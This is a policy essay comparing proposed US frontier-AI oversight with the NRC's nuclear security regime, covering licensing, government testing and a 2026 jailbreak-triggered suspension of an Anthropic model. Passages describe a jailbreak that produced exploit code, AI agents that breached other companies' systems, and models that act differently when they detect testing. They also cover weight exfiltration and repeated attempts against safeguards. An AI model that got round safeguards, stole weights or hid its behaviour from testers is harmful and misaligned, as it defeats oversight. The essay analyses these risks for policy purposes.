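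The comparisons support a narrower conclusion, that an agency whose main job was security would probably have set a stricter threat standard for the fuel plants, and perhaps for the reactors. DOE started from much the same intelligence as the NRC and revised its standard more quickly after 2003, while the NRC limited its standard to what it thought private guards could handle. A security agency would also have needed the money and legal powers to make the sites comply, and DOE, which had both, still took years.

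## What a civilian AI overseer could and could not copy

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate panel in May 2023 that he would create an agency to license any AI project above a certain level of capability. The agency could revoke the licence of a developer that broke its safety standards, as the NRC can for civilian nuclear sites. Altman and two colleagues wrote the same month that the most advanced AI would probably also need something like the IAEA to inspect projects in different countries. The campaign group ControlAI has proposed an independent American agency to set and enforce security and safety standards for frontier models, the most capable AI systems.

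The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in 2023 that licensing could control powerful models only while few organisations could afford to train them. They also feared that licensing would leave a few large companies in charge. The first objection is serious because reactors stay expensive and hard to hide, while the cost of matching any given AI model tends to fall. A threshold that catches every dangerous model this year may therefore miss some in a few years.

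The NRC is also a less settled model than it was in 2023. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* argues that White House executive orders eroded the agency's independence in 2025. One order told the NRC to consult the Defense Department and DOE about radiation limits, although the institute believes both have an incentive to speed up AI adoption. If the institute is right, demand for AI is weakening a regulator that AI policy might copy.

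### Who does the work now

The nearest American counterpart to the NRC's security staff is a small centre in NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It opened as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The centre's access to models has depended on agreements with companies. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let NIST test their major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover some leading developers.

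Some of the testing needs secret knowledge, because only weapons experts can tell whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons is dangerous. DOE's National Nuclear Security Administration was already testing Anthropic's models in a classified setting before November 2024, when the centre set up a task force with DOE and its laboratories, the Defense Department, Homeland Security and others to test models for national-security risks.

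In June 2026 President Trump issued executive order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which called for a classified way of measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber attacks. The order gives the most important judgement, how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks. Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The Commerce Department, through NIST, is only consulted.

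By November CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). One director had lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The center's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that CAISI's staff were also informally reporting to a White House office. A month earlier, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) had relayed a news report that the administration planned to move three senior officials there. The same month, the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

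Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. Both could be true. The NRC's security office gained influence after 2001, when the commissioners made security a priority, and stopped being a separate office when later commissioners had other priorities.

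Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department and began without legal power to demand access to models. It has a much larger budget and has stayed a technical testing body that, unlike Britain's nuclear regulator, does not license anyone. Anthropic has said the institute helped test the safeguards on one of its models in 2026.

### Proposals for a permanent body

Several proposals would strengthen AI oversight. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to put the Commerce Department's centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Claims Journal (2026) reported that in July the administration was considering an independent regulator modelled on Finra, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. It would vet AI models with the industry's input and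 report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would instead make developers submit advanced models to an evaluation programme at DOE.

| Proposal | Where the overseer would sit | Main advantage | Main risk, judging by the NRC's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte's bill | Commerce Department | Keeps existing staff and agreements | Little power to make companies act |
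| Finra-like body | Under the SEC | Money and expertise from the industry | Companies influence the tests they face |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | DOE | Weapons experts and classified laboratories | A department that uses and promotes AI also judges it |
| ControlAI's proposal | Independent agency | Power to set and enforce rules | A president can remove its leaders |

The DOE option is the strongest technically. It also comes closest to repeating the AEC's mistake, because the department overseeing AI would also have reasons to want it to advance quickly. Testing could stay in DOE's laboratories while another agency decided what the results meant.

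Finra can discipline stockbrokers, so an industry-run body need not be weak. But the nuclear industry managed the mock attackers who tested its own guards, and at one point the company that supplied the attackers also supplied the guards at about half the sites. An industry-run body for AI would need testers whose income did not depend on the companies they tested.

A law establishing an AI overseer would protect it less than it once would have, because the Supreme Court decided in June 2026 that the president could dismiss members of a similar independent commission. But a law would still help. The NRC could dissolve its security office without asking Congress because no law had created that office. Without a law, an office can expect to be renamed and left without a director, as CAISI has been. A law could also require the overseer to publish results, and the White House could not cancel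 that requirement informally.

The proposals would work better if they defined the harm they want to prevent. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill dated July 2026, does this. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" includes a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The NRC's security rules for radioactive sources count early deaths and serious injuries but leave out economic damage, which has distorted its decisions on smaller sources. An AI overseer could avoid years of argument by deciding at the start which harms count.

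### Orders without a licence

The NRC could act quickly after September 11 because every power plant had a licence it could change. No federal AI licence exists, and executive order 14409 states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory one. Ten days after signing the order, the administration wanted to stop a company from offering a model.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. On June 12 the company received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government had provided only verbal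 evidence. Anthropic understood that someone had found a "jailbreak", a way to get around the model's safeguards.

The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tested other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all of them could produce the same exploit code.

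Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were very strong. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30.

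This account comes from the company that lost business, so it probably leaves out the government's best arguments. The government may also have known something it could not put in a letter. Even so, the directive was a worse tool than an NRC order. After September 11, power plant licensees could read the measures the NRC ordered, object to particular ones and ask for a hearing. The directive specified whom Anthropic had to exclude but not what it had to fix, and in practice Anthropic had to exclude everyone in order to exclude foreigners.

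Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the administration also informally asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A request can be quicker than an order, but a company does not know what will happen if it refuses, and outsiders cannot tell what it agreed to.

Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law. An AI overseer could copy most of the NRC's procedure for this. It would need the power to issue binding orders that take effect at once, and a duty to explain its reasons to cleared company staff. The process would also need a short deadline for objections and a date on which each order expires unless the agency starts a public rulemaking. The NRC's orders had no such expiry date, which is one reason plants worked under "interim" measures for seven years.

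The agency would also need a written test for when to act. Anthropic has proposed scoring a jailbreak by how much capability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how much effort an attack would take and how easily others could find it. NRC threat staff ask similar questions about weapons, including how easily terrorists could get them. The scale looks sensible, but Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The NRC's experience with the nuclear industry suggests the agency should make its own assessment before it hears the companies' view.

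An order of this kind works only if the company still controls the model. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off because customers used it through Anthropic's or its partners' computers. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can keep a copy and no agency can recall it, so an overseer would have to decide before release.

### The attackers a company must stop

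Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its owner's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the attacker each should stop. The first should stop amateurs, the third should stop criminal groups and insiders, and the fifth should stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

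These levels resemble the design basis threat in that a company can work out its defences once it knows which attackers it must stop. They also avoid a fault GAO found at nuclear plants in the 1970s, when each utility in effect chose its own level of protection. But RAND's levels are only advice, and executive order 14409, which sets a threshold for how dangerous a model is, sets no standard for how well its developer must protect it.

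Companies therefore write their own standards. Anthropic's 2025 standard for its most capable models covered criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but excluded state programmes that specifically targeted the company. The NRC similarly does not require licensees to defend against enemies of the United States, for much the same reason, which is that a private company cannot outspend a foreign intelligence service.

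The NRC's rule makes much less sense for AI. A foreign army is very unlikely to attack a reactor, because that would start a war and risk American retaliation. A state that copied a model's weights might go unnoticed, and would probably not face a military response if it were caught. States are also among the attackers with the most to gain from stealing weights, so excluding them would leave out some of the most likely thieves.

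The government has offered AI companies some help with attacks they could not stop alone. The Congressional Research Service describes a June 2026 presidential memorandum that directs the Defense Department, DOE, the NSA and the director of national intelligence to work with the industry on securing data centres and advanced AI. This could include joint testing, information and technical support, but the memorandum does not make any agency responsible for stopping an attack that a company cannot.

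Britain's nuclear arrangement is a better model here than the NRC's. For AI, a government department that can draw on the intelligence agencies would write the threat standard. It would also list which attackers each company must stop and which the state must stop, and accept responsibility for the state's share. The overseer would then check the companies' defences. Its inspectors would not have to judge what companies could afford. The NRC's analysts had to make that judgment, which led them to adopt a figure proposed by the industry.

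### A theft that leaves nothing missing

The NRC's accounting rules depend on material being in only one place. If a thief takes 3 kg of uranium, a careful inventory should eventually come up 3 kg short. Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would find nothing missing.

A company can instead watch and limit the data leaving its computers. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 1 billion bits a second could copy it out in 8,000 seconds, a little over two hours. If the company limits outgoing data to 10 million bits a second, the same copy takes 800,000 seconds, more than nine days. Anthropic announced a limit of this kind in 2025.

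The limit serves much the same purpose as the tests at the most sensitive fuel plants, which must detect a large sudden loss within three or seven working days. It gives the company time to notice a theft. A thief could still compress the model or use several routes, so the limit is useful only if somebody investigates unusual traffic.

Recovering stolen uranium removes the danger, but recovering a stolen AI model may not, because police cannot know how many copies the thief made. An AI overseer would therefore have to rely mostly on preventing theft, while the NRC can also rely on detection and recovery.

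Computer chips are easier to account for than software. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of them, in buildings that use a lot of electricity, so an overseer could require the chips' owners to report where they are and what they are used for. These reports could help the overseer find undeclared developers, but would not reveal the theft of a model. They would become less useful if dangerous models became cheap to train, as Kapoor and Narayanan expected.

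### When the system is the threat

Unlike uranium, an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks) can take actions nobody intended. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. Within days, a White House official announced that the government had settled the details of its voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities.

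The closest NRC equivalent to an AI agent is the insider. Licensees screen their staff, limit where each person can go and make it hard for one person to do serious damage. Developers can apply the last two measures to AI agents by limiting what an agent can reach and requiring a person to approve risky actions.

Screening is much harder to copy. A background check assumes that a person's past behaviour is some guide to the future. Developers can test a model at length, but it may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. One model can also run as thousands of copies, which would probably all share any dangerous tendency. The NRC assumes that most employees are trustworthy, but an AI overseer has less reason to assume this about a model.

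The boundary between safety and security is less clear for AI than for nuclear power. A model that breaks into another company's network by mistake causes the same damage as a criminal using that model to break in, and the same test of its hacking ability is relevant to both risks. This is a better argument for putting safety and security under one agency than the NRC had in 2026, when it merged its security staff into offices organised around reactors.

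Executive order 14409 only partly follows this logic. Its tests measure what a model could do in a cyber attack, not whether it would attempt one unprompted. The Congressional Research Service sees a wider shift in federal policy from AI safety to protecting AI from outside threats. An overseer that inherited that division would be responsible for stopping thieves and hackers, but nobody would be clearly responsible for breaches like those in the summer.

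### What outsiders may read

The NRC's middle category, Safeguards Information, lets guards and local police read security plans without a clearance. Federal law has no equivalent for AI. AI test methods and results are either classified or controlled by the company that made the model.

Executive order 14409 makes the benchmarking process classified and leaves the government to share its assessments with developers "as appropriate". The White House finished the voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Rozen reported that officials gave no immediate details of how they would report results or which measures they would use. An attacker might learn something from the test questions, but publishing the rules for reporting results seems unlikely to help one.

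Companies can keep secrets too. For example, a developer could let outside evaluators study its internal data, then remove some of the evidence from their published report, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

That reason might be sound, but the same details could also be worth a lot of money to the developer's competitors. Readers could not tell which concern explained a particular cut, and the company itself would have decided what to cut.

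Congress could create a protected category for AI by copying the 1980 law on Safeguards Information, including its limits on what the agency may withhold. An AI version could cover defences for model weights, uncorrected weaknesses in safeguards, and test questions that would help someone build a weapon. Outside evaluators could read this information after a background check.

DOE's weapons experts and Anthropic have shown that a middle way is practical. They worked together on a classifier for dangerous nuclear questions, using risk indicators that DOE could share with the company's technical staff.

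The category would also need an independent person to remove labels. The NRC could apply a lesser label without such limits, and it used that label to conceal a dangerous uranium spill for more than a year. An AI company reporting a serious accident might well ask for similar secrecy, and its national security arguments would sound just as reasonable. The law should require accidents and their causes to be made public after a fixed time, with the sensitive details removed.

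Collecting all this in one place is risky, and the Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding details of models and cyber threats could become targets. Under NRC rules, most security plans stay at the sites they describe. An AI overseer could likewise inspect sensitive documents at a company's offices instead of keeping copies.

### When companies learn first

Intelligence mostly moves from other agencies through the NRC to licensees. Licensees report drones and suspicious events, but they do not usually know more about terrorists than the FBI does.

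AI companies may discover threats before any government. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they had existed all along, and the companies said they were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

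The companies handled this responsibly, as far as outsiders can see. They also pointed out that finding a weakness before a model's release gives defenders time to act, which is a good reason to test models this way. Both planned to move their own systems to newer cryptographic standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than previously planned.

But the public learned of the discovery in a confusing way. The government mentioned it in an announcement on December 2, and the companies confirmed it three days later. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets before the administration and the companies coordinated their statements.

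Coordination helps when a careless detail could guide an attacker, but it also means that the companies that made the discovery help reassure the public, with no independent agency to confirm what they say. The NRC's record shows why such reassurances need checking. In 1977 its senior staff official told Congress that the NRC had no evidence of a significant theft of nuclear material, although the CIA had given the commissioners reasons to doubt that. An AI overseer would need technical staff who could check a company's findings, and a rule that its own public statements separate what it has verified from what it has only been told.

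Reporting should also be mandatory. Executive order 14409 sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to find software flaws and coordinate repairs, but companies join it voluntarily. Anthropic promised in June to take part, to tell the government about significant jailbreaks, and to share its threat reports before publishing them. The next discovery could come from a company that has made no such promise. American power plants have had to report drone sightings since 2024, although most turn out to be nothing. An unexpected result in a model's tests seems at least as worth reporting.

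The NRC's reporting rules rely on licensees to recognise reportable events. An AI developer may not know that its model has found something important, or may disagree with the government about what is dangerous, as Anthropic did in June. An AI agency would rely less on the companies' judgement if its staff worked inside them, as NRC inspectors do at power plants. Those staff would need to understand the research as well as the researchers do, and to hire them the government would have to compete with some of the highest salaries in any industry.

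### Testing by outsiders

AI developers already use something like the NRC's mock attacks, called red-teaming, in which people try to make a model do something harmful or break through its safeguards. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic spent thousands of hours on this with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff. The company wrote that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

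The later discovery by Amazon's researchers suggests that a tester the developer did not appoint can be useful. Similarly, GAO learned more about the NRC's licensing by posing as a customer than anyone could have learned from the agency's procedures. The Amazon discovery does not show that the testing failed, since the researchers' technique was narrow and Anthropic had said such techniques would probably turn up.

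A clean test result is also less reassuring for an AI model than for a power plant. An armed group that attacks a plant gets one attempt, while someone attacking a model can often try again easily until something works. If testers make 10,000 independent attempts to break a safeguard and all of them fail, they can be 95 percent confident that the chance of success per attempt is below about 3 in 10,000. But if the true chance were 3 in 10,000, an attacker who also made 10,000 attempts would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

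A developer can reduce the danger from people who keep trying to get past a safeguard by detecting and blocking them, so the overseer should test this monitoring as well as the safeguard. Testing only the safeguard would be similar to the NRC's mistake of ending a mock attack as soon as the guards stop it, which leaves the inner defences untested.

Independence matters as much as skill. CAISSI works partly through private firms. In October 2026 one of them, Scale, published a benchmark that helps agencies judge how much a model could help someone misuse chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale also sells services to AI developers, and Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49 percent of it in 2025. This is the sort of relationship that made GAO question the independence of the nuclear industry's mock attackers.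 The benchmark may still be sound, and publishing it lets other experts look for flaws.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to another concentration of roles. Under executive order 14409, the NSA's director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. The paper proposes using federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities, and they do not depend on the developers for money because their contracts restrict outside work. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

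This is a good proposal, and it could start without a new agency. But the centres depend on the Defense Department for money, so they might hesitate to contradict it. They would protect the process better from company pressure than from government pressure.

The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners that get early access to powerful models. In 2006, GAO asked the NRC's commissioners for written criteria on the threat standard but never really got them. An AI overseer could write such criteria before it makes any decisions it would have to defend.

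An overseer could also publish a yearly count of the safeguards its testers broke and withhold names and methods until developers had fixed the problems. For years the NRC's count of failed mock attacks gave the public one of its few measures of whether guards were improving. CAISSI has stopped publishing its test reports, and Congress began asking why in August 2026.
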